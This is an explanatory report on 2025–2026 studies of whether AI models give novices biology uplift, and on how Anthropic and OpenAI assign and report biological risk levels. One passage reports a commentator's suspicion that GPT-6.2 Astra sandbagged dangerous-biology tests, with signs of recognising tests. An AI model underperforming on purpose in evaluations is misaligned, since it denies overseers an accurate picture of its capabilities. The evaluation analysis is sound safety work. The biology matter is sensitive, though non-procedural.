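Active Site ran the largest laboratory trial of whether AI helps people do biology between June and August 2025. One of its authors writes in a post for METR (2026) that they ran it because models had begun to beat experts on written biology tests, but it was unclear whether a novice could use one to do laboratory work that would otherwise be out of reach. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

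The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. They all took a four-hour course in using AI models. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 of them to the AI group and 76 to the internet group. Over eight weeks, both groups worked in a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in 39 four-hour sessions. Network blocks stopped the internet group from using chatbots and AI search summaries, and stopped both groups from asking other people for help.

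Together, the tasks modelled *reverse genetics*, which means making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants got goals but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items. They could try each task as often as they liked. For safety, Active Site used a virus that doesn't cause disease, and kept the materials for different tasks unrelated to each other.

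The scorers received coded samples from both groups mixed together. After the study, the team lowered the standard for virus production to a fifth of its original level because it had given participants too little material to reach that level. It made this change before the analysts learned who was in which group, so it couldn't have chosen the new standard to favour either group.

The main outcome was the share of people who completed all three core tasks. (Some of the percentages below follow from the differences and ratios in the paper.)

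| Task | AI group | Internet group |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Only four people in the AI group and five in the internet group completed the core tasks. The planned test of whether the AI group did better gave a P value of 0.759. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to AI about 76% of the time. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with anything from AI cutting novices' success rate to about a quarter to AI multiplying it by 2.6.

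The clearest sign of a benefit was in growing cells, where the AI group succeeded more often and about six days sooner. The difference in success rates just missed the usual 5% threshold (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference was larger (80% against 63%) and passed the threshold (P = 0.025). This result deserves less weight because Hong and colleagues tested several tasks without correcting for the number of tests, and AI may itself have affected who kept attending.

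Because most tasks had so few successes, the team also combined all five in one statistical model that allows for differences in difficulty and in people's ability. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. The team hadn't planned this analysis before seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than the main test.

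For the three core tasks together, the same model estimates a ratio of 1.32, even though the AI group did slightly worse on them. This is because the model also uses results from the separate tasks, where the AI group mostly did better. Readers who doubt that those results should count are left with a comparison in which only nine people succeeded.

Hong and colleagues also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps. The AI group had a higher completion rate on every step except the final step of assembling DNA. AI seems to have helped people start tasks and get further with them, but not necessarily finish them.

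### How participants used the models

The AI group sent an average of 23 prompts a day, and 60% of its members uploaded images to the models. Members who used the models more weren't significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Between weeks two and eight, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped.

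The benefit may have been small because laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which a video conveys better than text. Bad advice from the models may also have contributed. Hindustan Times quotes Joe Torres, a senior author of the trial, as saying that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

The distinction matters because better models would fix bad advice but might not improve anyone's manual skill. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, looked for the cause in the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. Their analysis, by SecureBio and RAND, concentrates on the DNA assembly task. Before starting the laboratory work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA by examining sequences on a computer, which a language model ought to help with.

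In the AI group, more people failed because of a bad plan than because of the hands-on work. Of the 60 people who requested any materials, 31 ended with a plan that couldn't work, 17 had a workable plan but failed to carry it out, and 12 completed the task. The original analysis made the hands-on work look like the main obstacle because it counted 56 people as having requested the right pieces, and only 12 of them (21%) succeeded. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. According to the notebooks, only 29 people had both the right pieces and a suitable method in their final attempt, and 12 of those 29 (41%) succeeded.

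The 41% may overestimate how well the others would have done with a good plan, since people who chose the right pieces may also have been more careful in the lab. Still, faulty planning clearly held back many participants, and the transcripts show that the models often gave incorrect advice.

### Novices working at a computer

A second study from February 2026 found a much larger benefit on tasks that people could do without a laboratory. Zhang, Knight and colleagues, mostly from Scale AI and SecureBio, used eight sets of biology tasks, including SecureBio's virology test, in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026). People had an hour and a half per question on some sets, and up to 13 hours on the longest task.

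Ten people with backgrounds such as English, film and psychology answered the written questions over two months. They alternated from task to task between having AI and having only the internet, so each person's results with AI could be compared with their own results without it. Another 47 people, who had technical backgrounds and could program, were randomly assigned to do the coding tasks either with AI or with only the internet.

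AI multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4.16 (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The paper describes this as "4.16× more accurate", but odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so they can rise faster than accuracy. Adjusted accuracy was about three and a half times as high with AI, rising from about 5% to just over 17%.

On the virology test, novices scored 5.1% with the internet and 27.7% with AI, while experts without AI had averaged 22.2%. On a test about human pathogens, novices scored 10.4% with the internet and 41.3% with AI, while experts scored 31.0%. Experts did better than novices with AI on a molecular biology test, scoring 32.5% against 25.3%. These comparisons somewhat favour the novices, because they had up to 90 minutes for each question and the experts had 15 to 30.

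The models often did better alone than with a novice. On the molecular biology test, they scored 49.2% alone, nearly twice as much as the people using them. The novices were therefore missing correct answers that the models could give, perhaps because they couldn't tell which answers to trust. Even when AI users said they were completely confident, they averaged only about 45%.

In one long virology task, AI brought no benefit. The internet group scored 58.2% and the AI group 53.4%, which is not a meaningful difference. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because they gave everyone the key scientific paper, so nobody needed AI to find it. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions, which makes the result hard to interpret.

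The paper's conclusion about safeguards is weaker than its conclusion about uplift. It says that most AI users (89.6%) "reported little difficulty" in getting dual-use information, but the main text explains that these people gave no indication of difficulty, which isn't the same as reporting that it was easy. The researchers based the figure largely on participants' written comments, which AI models helped classify. Some questions also gave the models little reason to refuse, since SecureBio had kept overtly hazardous material out of its virology test.

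### Why the two results differ

A written task ends with a correct answer, but in a laboratory someone still has to carry out the procedure over several days without contaminating the cells or mixing up the tubes. A novice also has to spot and describe problems that a written question would already describe.

The two studies also counted success differently. Zhang and colleagues scored each task separately, whereas Active Site's main outcome required success on three tasks. If AI raised the chance of success on each of three independent tasks from 40% to 50%, the chance of completing all three would rise from 6.4% to 12.5%. In groups the size of Active Site's, about five people would complete all three without AI and about ten with it, and luck could easily hide or reverse a difference that small.

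The internet was also a better alternative to AI in the laboratory than on the virology test. Many videos show how to grow cells, and 55% of the internet group managed it. But few web pages answer a specialist's question about a failed virology experiment, and the internet group scored 5.1% on the virology test, hardly better than guessing.

The choice of models probably explains little of the difference between the two studies' results. Both offered OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The laboratory trial ran with the safety classifiers off and added GPT-5 about two weeks before the end, so its participants had, if anything, better tools. In the computer study, Opus 4 became available halfway through, and only 11% of participants used it.

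Developers have since replaced all these models, and nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial with 2026 models. The nearest substitute is the analysis by Rodriguez and colleagues, which found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants. The newer models also respond better to badly written prompts, so a new trial could find more uplift.

Better advice might have roughly doubled the number of people in the AI group who completed that task. If all 60 people who requested DNA had ended with a workable plan, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 people in the AI group would have completed it. The actual number was 12, compared with 14 in the internet group. The estimate of 25 is probably too high, for the reason given above, but it shows that a trial with mid-2025 models is poor evidence about the models of late 2026.

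### Whether a trial can rank developers

Neither study can show whose model gives the most help. The AI group in Active Site's trial could use any model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, switch between them or use several at once. OpenAI's models generated 41.7% of the text (measured in tokens, the small units that models process), Google's 32.6% and Anthropic's 25.7%. Hong and colleagues don't appear to report success rates by company. The trial excluded other developers' models, so it provides no evidence about DeepSeek's or xAI's.

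Participants in the AI group chose their own models, so dividing the group by favourite model afterwards wouldn't reliably show which model helped more. If the most capable people preferred Claude, Claude would look more helpful than it was. A fair comparison would need a separate, randomly assigned group for each company's models.

Those groups would have to be large. Suppose that novices complete the core tasks 5% of the time with one company's model and 10% of the time with another's. Researchers usually want 80% *power*, which means an 80% chance of detecting a difference that really exists. They also usually accept a 5% chance of announcing a difference when there is none, which is the significance level. The number of people needed in each group is approximately

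n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates and p̄ is their average. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.842 from the power. With 5% and 10%, the answer is about 435 people in each group. Active Site's test looked for a difference in one direction only, which would reduce the number to about 343, but a tester comparing two companies should be prepared for either to come out ahead.

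The required number falls quickly as the difference grows:

| Success with the first model | Success with the second | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | about 76 |
| 5% | 15% | about 140 |
| 5% | 10% | about 435 |
| 5% | 7% | about 2,200 |

A trial with groups the size of Active Site's could therefore reliably detect a fourfold difference between two companies' models, but not a twofold one. Detecting a twofold difference would require 870 people, nearly six times as many as Active Site recruited, and roughly 136,000 hours in the laboratory if each person attended all 39 sessions. The last row has a ratio of 1.4, Active Site's estimate for AI against no AI. The leading companies' models may well differ from each other by less than that.

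Comparing the results of separate trials is harder still. Anthropic's uplift trial for Claude Opus 4, for example, tested only one company's model. Suppose a rival ran a trial with identical tasks and similar people, and each company compared its AI group with its own internet group. The comparison between companies would contain the random error of four groups instead of two. If the success rate was 10% with the rival's model and 5% in the other three groups, detecting the difference would take about 730 people per group. Real trials also differ in their tasks, participants and scoring, and a larger sample doesn't correct for that.

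Researchers could reduce these numbers by using a more sensitive measure, such as how many steps each person completes. They could also have each person try both companies' models on written tasks, as Zhang and colleagues did with AI and the internet. This works less well for lab work, because someone who has learned to grow cells with one model no longer needs much help from the next. Either way, anyone citing the ranking would have to say that it concerns partial progress or written answers.

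A laboratory ranking might be out of date before anyone could use it. Active Site's trial ended in August 2025 and its paper appeared in February 2026, the same month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. A full comparison would also require every company to supply a version of its model without classifiers.

A claim that one company's model gives novices more uplift than another's therefore needs unusually strong evidence. If the speaker means practical laboratory work, neither Active Site's trial nor the computer study supports the claim. The speaker may be relying on written tests or expert opinion, which can be good evidence of what a model knows but don't measure how much it helps a person. Someone who has trial results should be able to say how many people were in each group and how many succeeded, since neither figure would help an attacker.

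### Two readings of the null result

Some people find the laboratory trial reassuring. Participants had some of the best models of the time without safety classifiers, along with free materials, a working laboratory and eight weeks to practise. A real attacker would have to find the laboratory and materials, and would face harder versions of some tasks. Even so, only about 5% of the AI group completed the core tasks. Experts and experienced forecasters had expected 27% to succeed with AI and 12% without. According to the combined analysis, AI is also unlikely to have multiplied success on a typical task by more than about 2.6.

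It isn't clear how much even a large uplift would increase the danger. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future version of the trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. These are only opinions, but if they are right, the danger rises much more slowly than novices' success in the laboratory.

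The opposing view is that the trial was too small and too early to reassure anyone. Active Site had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Because the actual rates were much lower, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes the results as a positive but not statistically significant trend. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate, partly because models and people's skill in using them keep improving.

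The trial also covered only novices, and trained biologists may get much more from the same models.

The reassuring view is reasonable for novices using mid-2025 chatbots, which evidently didn't turn many of them into competent virologists. It isn't reasonable for 2026 models, which make fewer of the mistakes that held participants back, or for people who already have laboratory skills. A developer that cites the trial to show that its current model is safe is relying on a test that used older models and probably wouldn't have detected even a doubling of the odds.

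## How Anthropic and OpenAI decide and report a model's biological risk level

Developers can't run a large laboratory trial before every release, so they judge how dangerous a model might be from written tests, short trials and experts' opinions. Anthropic and OpenAI each use this evidence to assign the model a level, which determines the safeguards it needs. Comparing the two companies' levels alone can be misleading because each company has its own definitions, tests and way of handling doubt.

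### Claude Opus 4 and a risk Anthropic couldn't rule out

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Anthropic designed them for models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain, and use, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It didn't claim that Opus 4 could do this. It called the decision to use them "precautionary and provisional", and said the model's knowledge had improved so much that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible".

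Anthropic reported ten biology evaluations of the model, a large number for the time. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), written for the research organisation Epoch AI, examined them along with what seven other developers had published. OpenAI had reported four evaluations for o3 and o4-mini, with less detail on each. About 40% of Anthropic's biology evaluations were benchmarks with fixed answers, compared with about half of OpenAI's.

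One of the ten was a purely written trial in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon. People with the internet scored 25%. Anthropic reported the result as a multiple of this baseline and set five times the baseline as the sign of "significant additional risk".

Ho and Berg point out that a fivefold uplift from 25% requires a score of 125%. If the highest possible score was 100%, a model that helped everyone write a perfect plan would have produced only a fourfold uplift, and no model could have crossed the threshold. The threshold makes sense if scores could exceed 100%, but Anthropic published neither the range of scores nor the marking guide.

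A multiple of this kind also depends heavily on how well people do without the model. If the internet group in a rival's similar trial scored 50% out of a possible 100%, the rival's model could not show an uplift above two, however good its advice. It would then look less dangerous than a model with an uplift of three from a 25% baseline, even if the people using it had written better plans.

### What Epoch AI concluded

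Of the three published benchmarks that appeared most often in the developers' reports, Ho and Berg consider SecureBio's virology test by far the most informative, because it covers practical problems in work with animal viruses. LAB-Bench covers general biology. One part tests whether models can find errors that its makers inserted into published laboratory protocols, but a real attacker could look up the correct protocol. WMDP's multiple-choice questions often resemble a science quiz, possibly because its makers intended it mainly for research on removing dangerous knowledge from models.

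By mid-2025, leading models had come close to the top score on most public biology benchmarks. A low score on such a test is good evidence that a model adds little danger, but a high score is hard to interpret. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its model could help an amateur build a weapon. Suppose also that a model that could help would pass a benchmark 99% of the time, and one that couldn't would still pass 60% of the time. Failing the benchmark would lower the chance that the model is dangerous to about 0.3%, but passing would raise it only to about 15%. A developer whose models pass every such test can't use the results to show that they are dangerous or to rule it out. Anthropic was roughly in this position with Opus 4.

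The other evaluations might have been more conclusive, but developers described them so briefly that outsiders had to trust the results. Ho and Berg accept that some secrecy protects dangerous information, but they doubt that this explains all the omissions, since the missing details included the range of possible scores and how hard testers tried to bring out a model's abilities. Companies also have a reason to test less thoroughly or report selectively, because finding that a model is dangerous leads to extra safeguards and delays.

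Sceptics of AI-enabled bioweapons objected instead that written tests leave out the hardest parts of the work, namely manual skill and access to an equipped laboratory. Ho and Berg agree that the tests barely measured either, but they think the objection is overstated. Expert virologists don't seem to treat manual skill as a much bigger obstacle than the others, and quite a few people already have access to suitable laboratories. The later analysis of Active Site's trial gives Ho and Berg some support, since on the DNA task, bad plans stopped more of the novices who had AI than poor technique did.

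Despite these criticisms, Epoch AI's researchers thought Anthropic was largely right to apply the stronger protections. The tests gave no strong evidence that Opus 4 could help an amateur build a weapon, but they made it plausible. Anthropic acknowledged much of the uncertainty, writing that it wasn't sure how uplift in an evaluation translates into uplift in the real world and that its best estimates relied on a probabilistic model. It also said it had funded longer studies of laboratory skill.

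### CB-1, CB-2 and Claude Mythos 5.1

By 2026, Anthropic had separate thresholds for known and novel weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to create, obtain and deploy known chemical or biological weapons. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the extremely specialised expertise that a well-resourced team would otherwise need to design and deploy novel ones. Anthropic treats several Claude models, including Claude Mythos 5.1, as having reached CB-1, but it concluded before releasing Mythos 5.1 that the model had not reached CB-2.

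CB-2 concerns people who are already experts, so it requires different evidence. A model that can tell a novice why a cell culture died won't necessarily help a team of trained virologists invent something new. Anthropic relied mostly on tests in which experts and non-experts tried to get dangerous help from the model. It judged that Mythos 5.1 fell short in strategic judgement and expert-level ideas, and that its technical guidance was poorly calibrated, meaning that the model's confidence didn't reliably indicate whether it was right.

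Outside reviewers who studied the public evidence agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably doesn't reach CB-2, but they were less satisfied with how Anthropic reached that conclusion. The exercises may have involved fewer than ten experts, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. If each expert independently had a 30% chance of discovering a model's dangerous ability, three experts would all miss it 34% of the time (0.7³), while ten would all miss it about 3% of the time. The reviewers also worried that slow, subjective exercises won't keep up with the models, and they knew of no new automated test for CB-2 since the one Anthropic introduced with Opus 4.8 in late May.

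That automated test asks the model to analyse and design RNA sequences. Anthropic told its human participants to spend no more than two to three hours on it. The model got a graphics processor, one million tokens and two hours for running tools. The reviewers estimated that the humans had two to ten times the model's resources. They priced a million tokens at $50 and a suitable researcher's time at $150 to $250 an hour. At those rates, two to three hours of a researcher's time costs $300 to $750, which is 6 to 15 times the cost of the model's tokens, excluding the processor.

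Equal spending may not be the right rule for a test of danger, though it is a natural one for a contest between people and models. CB-2 concerns a well-resourced team, which would spend more than $50. Models often do better on hard problems when they can work for longer, and Mythos 5.1 apparently hadn't reached the top score. The reviewers asked Anthropic to raise the allowance, justify it, or show how the score changes as the allowance grows. Showing how the score changes would be the most informative, because the objection would be largely resolved if the score had levelled off well before a million tokens.

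In an update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it tests capabilities at a model's maximum reasoning effort to get an upper bound, and tests safety behaviour at the lowest settings because most people use those. This is a sensible way to avoid underestimating either risk. But a test at maximum effort can still understate what a model can do if it limits the model's time or tools.

Too small a budget matters more for CB-2 than it would for CB-1. Underestimating Mythos 5.1 on a CB-1 test would have made no difference, since Anthropic already treats the model as having that ability. But the CB-2 finding is negative, and poor elicitation is the easiest way to get a negative finding wrong.

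The reviewers' strongest criticism was that Anthropic disclosed no outside assessment of Mythos 5.1's chemical and biological risk, although it gave third parties a near-final version to examine for other dangers, such as the model acting on its own. In contrast, SecureBio published an assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol's biological capabilities, for which OpenAI had switched off its filters. An outside assessment matters more when the evidence is a few private expert opinions, because readers have no scores to examine. The need to keep dangerous details secret is not a good reason to go without one, because an assessor could read those opinions in confidence, question Anthropic's staff and publish only a conclusion.

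### From "treating as High" to "meeting" the threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy for classifying dangerous capabilities, has a High level and, above it, a Critical level. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* defines the High threshold in biology as the ability to "meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm". OpenAI first applied the High level in July 2025 to ChatGPT agent, a product that carries out tasks on the web for its user, and applied it to GPT-5's reasoning model the following month. OpenAI says in the card that it had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 could give a novice such help, and that it applied the level as a precaution.

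*Risky Business*, from the nuclear and biological security nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), praises OpenAI for classifying ChatGPT agent as High without waiting for definitive evidence, and recommends this approach to other developers.

OpenAI's wording later changed. For GPT-Rosalind-5.5, the predecessor of its current biology model, OpenAI reports that the biological and chemical evaluations "met our threshold for High capability" and fell below Critical. OpenAI compares a model's scores with *indicative thresholds*, which are scores it has chosen as signs that a model may have reached a capability level, so meeting one does not show that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

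Infobae reports that OpenAI's indicative threshold on the test of hazardous biological knowledge was 80%. GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 78.3%, or 85.0% when refusals were counted as correct. With refusals counted this way, the model passed the thresholds on three of four tests, and OpenAI kept the High classification. OpenAI also cautioned that the tests measure specific abilities and don't fully examine whether a model could cause biological harm.

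Counting refusals as correct is a precaution, since a model could otherwise fall below the threshold just by refusing more questions. But a model that knew nothing and refused every question would get an adjusted score of 100%. The adjusted score is therefore best read as an upper limit on what the model knows, and it becomes less informative as the refusal rate rises.

### The biology tests for GPT-6.2

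Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and the lighter GPT-6.2 Sol both reached High in biology and chemistry, so the interesting question was how close they were to Critical. OpenAI's system card for the two models describes several tests of whether a model can do original research, an ability that matters much more to someone looking for a new threat than to a novice following a recipe.

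Bio-Probe tests whether a model can predict which hypotheses an experiment will support. As Turner describes, OpenAI collected 21 unpublished results from seven academics who did the experiments in 2025 or 2026. The model reads the background and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the experiment supported it. A model that does this well could help researchers, or attackers, avoid wasting months on ideas that don't work.

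Using unpublished results is a good way to stop a model from remembering the answers, but 21 experiments is a small sample. If a model made one prediction per experiment and got 14 right, its success rate would be 67%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 45% to 83%, which includes the 50% expected from coin tosses. The results may also be less varied than 21 unrelated ones would be, because each academic supplied three on average, possibly from the same line of research. If 15 of the experiments had supported their hypotheses, a program that always answered "yes" would be right 71% of the time. OpenAI appropriately calls the test exploratory.

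EUREKA-Bench tests whether a model can invent and program new prediction methods in computational biology. The tasks include predicting what an enzyme does, how stable a protein is and which bacteria a virus can infect. OpenAI measures how accurately each method predicts results the model hasn't seen, and grades its novelty separately. Both grades are necessary because a model could score well on accuracy by copying a known method, or on novelty by inventing a useless one. OpenAI uses the test because scientific creativity might lead to dangerous research that nobody has thought to test for. The tasks are harmless, so a high score would be at most indirect evidence of danger.

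In the third test, an outside group, Sequitur Research, measured how much laboratory work GPT-6.2 Astra could do by itself in a simulation. The model had to alter the DNA of three harmless organisms and design a two-stage check of its first findings. It had to plan the experiment, operate instruments, handle samples, recover from mistakes and interpret the data. The work would have taken weeks in a real laboratory. Nobody gave the model further guidance once a run had started.

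The simulation assumed an advanced, well-resourced facility, which few attackers have. It also can't include accidents its designers didn't think of. But it addresses the weakness that sceptics found in the 2025 tests, because a user needs less skill when the model can run the equipment.

Results on these tests and the older ones were mixed. According to thezvi, GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor on OpenAI's tests for the High level and made small net progress on those for Critical. SecureBio found both gains and losses, and two pandemic experts found the model weak at devising threats. Sequitur Research found large improvements, but these couldn't by themselves move the model up a level, because OpenAI has no indicative threshold for Sequitur's test and so hadn't decided what result would be worrying.

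GPT-6.2 Astra's lack of progress on OpenAI's own biology tests is odd, because OpenAI was advertising the model's scientific ability at the same time. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* calls it the best model in the world for scientists and reports a nine-percentage-point gain over GPT-6 Astra on a scientific computing benchmark. thezvi suspects *sandbagging*, which means performing below one's ability on a test. He points out that GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor did, and thinks it may have been less inclined to do well on dangerous biology.

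His explanation is possible, but there is little evidence for it. A model can improve at scientific computing without improving at dangerous biology, and a slight fall could also be due to chance. If the model did hold back, it apparently didn't do so on Sequitur's test, although an experiment on harmless organisms may have given it less reason to. The suspicion still matters for the classification, because a model could stay below Critical only because it hid its ability. thezvi doubts that the models should be rated Critical but isn't sure. OpenAI has begun to prepare for models reaching that level by developing four scenarios to guide its safeguards.

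### Why "High" and "CB-1" aren't places on one scale

The definitions of "High" and "CB-1" don't support the conclusion that an OpenAI model labeled "High" is more dangerous than an Anthropic model labeled "CB-1". Readers might assume it is because "high" sounds alarming and "1" sounds like the bottom of a scale.

| Level | Who gets the help | What the help is for | How much help |
|---|---|---|---|
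| Anthropic's CB-1 | People with basic technical backgrounds | Creating, obtaining and deploying known chemical or biological weapons | "Significantly" |
| OpenAI's High (biology) | A novice | Creating severe biological harm | "Meaningfully" |
| Anthropic's CB-2 | A well-resourced team | Designing and deploying a novel chemical or biological weapon | Enough to replace extremely specialised expertise |

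CB-1 and High are much closer to each other than either is to CB-2, but they differ in whom the model helps. CB-1 concerns people with a basic technical background, who may know more than the novices High refers to. A model that greatly helps someone with a year of laboratory training but does nothing for someone with none might therefore reach CB-1 and not High. Neither definition includes a number for "significantly" or "meaningfully", so two careful people could also disagree about whether a model qualifies if it raises an amateur's chance of success from 1% to 2%.

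Even if the companies' definitions were identical, they would use different tests to make their decisions. OpenAI's 80% threshold applies to its own test of hazardous knowledge, and Anthropic's fivefold threshold applied to its own planning trial. Ho and Berg noted in 2025 that nobody outside the companies could tell how o4-mini would have done on Anthropic's trial, although it was broadly as capable as Opus 4.

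Each level also covers a wide range of ability. OpenAI rated GPT-5 High in August 2025 and gave GPT-6.2 Astra the same level in November 2026. Between April and November 2026, the score of OpenAI's best model on SecureBio's virology test rose by about nine points, but the level stayed the same. Because one company's models can differ this much and share a level, readers can't compare two companies' levels to tell which has the more capable model.

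The levels also describe capability and not safeguards, so a higher level doesn't mean that a model is easier to misuse.

### How doubt raises a level

A precautionary level depends on what the developer knows as well as on what the model can do. Let q be the developer's estimate of the probability that a model has reached a threshold. Let C be the cost of applying safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary, and H the cost of leaving out safeguards that were needed. If the safeguards would prevent all of that harm, the developer should apply them when

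q × H > (1 − q) × C, or q > C / (C + H).

If a missing safeguard does 19 times as much harm as an unnecessary one, the developer should apply safeguards whenever q, the probability that the model needs them, is above 5%. It should do so even though the safeguards would usually be unnecessary.

Suppose that two companies have equally capable models and both use the 5% rule. The first company tests its model for months, commissions a laboratory trial and reduces q to 3%. The second runs a few benchmarks, which its model passes, but its q is still 15%, so it announces the higher level. A newspaper could report that the second company's model is more dangerous, when the only difference is that the company knows less about it.

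Thorough testing can also raise the level by revealing a danger that a careless company would have missed. A level announced as a precaution therefore doesn't show whether the developer found something worrying or didn't find enough reassuring evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI made this uncertainty clear in their wording for Opus 4 and GPT-5, but the names of the levels don't show it.

The rule also works only if the developer looks for the danger. Google DeepMind tested Gemini 2.5 Pro for it, though Ho and Berg found its evaluations less comprehensive than Anthropic's or OpenAI's. Benchmarks made up about 80% of Google DeepMind's biology evaluations, so it relied even more on tests that are better at ruling danger out than at confirming it. As far as Ho and Berg knew in June 2025, xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek hadn't published anything about whether they had tested their models for biological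 risk. Such a company has no alarming level to announce, so a reader who ranked developers by their levels would put it among the safest.

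## What a report must disclose to support a ranking

Requiring every developer to report the same information would make it harder for any of them to look safe by withholding it. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a reporting standard of this kind for tests of chemical and biological capability. Most of them work at METR, SecureBio, Stanford University or GovAI, and they consulted 23 other experts, including some at leading AI companies.

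STREAM covers benchmarks, but not uplift trials or exercises in which experts try to get dangerous help from a model. It applies to a single document, usually a system card, so a developer gets no credit for details that appear only in the benchmark's original paper.

### The six groups of criteria

The standard has 28 criteria in six groups. Three of the criteria connect a test to a danger. A developer has to name the ability that the test measures and describe who might misuse it and how. It has to include a sample question and answer, with the dangerous details blacked out if necessary. It also has to give the scores that would be strong evidence that the model has the ability or lacks it, and say whether it chose those scores before running the test. In an invented example, McCaslin and colleagues set the threshold at 60%, the score of science undergraduates. A model that scores below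 it almost certainly can't troubleshoot experiments like an expert, while a model that scores above it needs more testing. Without a threshold, a reader who sees a score of 55% can't tell whether to be reassured.

Nine criteria cover how testers built and graded the test, since these details affect how far to trust a score. A developer has to give the number of questions, the format of the answers, and how its experts wrote and checked the answer key. If people graded the answers, the developer has to describe who they were, how they worked and how often they agreed. If a model graded them, the developer has to name it, describe its instructions and disclose whether anyone compared its grades with human grades.

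The three criteria on elicitation cover the version of the model, the safeguards that were on, and the prompts, tools and computing budget the testers used. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate how elicitation affects scores with another invented model, which averages 47.3% in the standard set-up and 63.7% with additional software, higher resource limits and the best of five answers. Two developers with identical models could report different figures from this pair and appear to be 16 points apart.

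A developer has to summarize its results with suitable figures, usually the average and the maximum, because a single dangerous answer can matter more than a mediocre average. It also has to give a margin of error, the number of runs, and the results under other conditions, such as with different safeguards. If it tried no other conditions, it has to say so.

Five criteria concern the *baseline*, the result readers should compare the model's score with. The most informative baseline is usually human experts' performance, reported with their number, qualifications, time limit and rewards. Bored or hurried experts score badly, which makes a model look more dangerous than it is. A developer without a human baseline has to explain why and offer another comparison. McCaslin and colleagues warn that comparing each model only with other models can hide a gradual rise in scores. If each new model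 scores four points above the last, and the developer calls each step small, the score rises 20 points over five releases without anyone raising an alarm.

The remaining five criteria cover the developer's conclusion. The report must explain which evidence led to it and what results would have changed it. It must also predict how much the model might improve over the next few months as people find better ways to use it. It must disclose how long staff had to study the results before release and whether they disagreed about them.

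A reviewer gives each criterion one point, half a point or nothing. Some criteria are alternatives, so no test has to meet all 28. A multiple-choice test with a human baseline, for example, has to meet 20. McCaslin and colleagues think a report that falls short on any criterion doesn't give outsiders enough information to scrutinise the work.

STREAM also stresses that it judges only the reporting, so a developer could get full marks for perfectly describing a worthless test. STREAM scores can therefore rank developers by how openly they report their tests, but not models by safety.

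### What three system cards left out

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, who helped write STREAM, applied it to three model reports in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (October 2025). The reports, published in spring 2025, covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They were among the most detailed available. Some other companies had published too little to make the exercise worthwhile.

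For eight of the 23 criteria that Reed and colleagues counted, at least one report met the criterion fully. For another eight, the best report met it only partly, and no report met the other seven. The results for individual tests were worse than this combined result. Anthropic's report at least partly met no more than 11 of 23 criteria on any test, and Google DeepMind's no more than 5 of 19. OpenAI's met 11 of 20 on a test about laboratory protocols but only 8 of 22 on a set of long written questions.

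All three reports gave results for some version of SecureBio's virology test, but they described it differently:

| | o3 | Claude Opus 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counted as a right answer | Picking the one correct option | Picking every correct option | Picking the one correct option |
| Labelled confidence interval | No | No | Yes |
| Experts' score for comparison | Yes | Yes | No |

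Ranking the three models by these scores would mix results from two formats, one much harder than the other. The tests of o3 and Gemini also used an early version of the questions.

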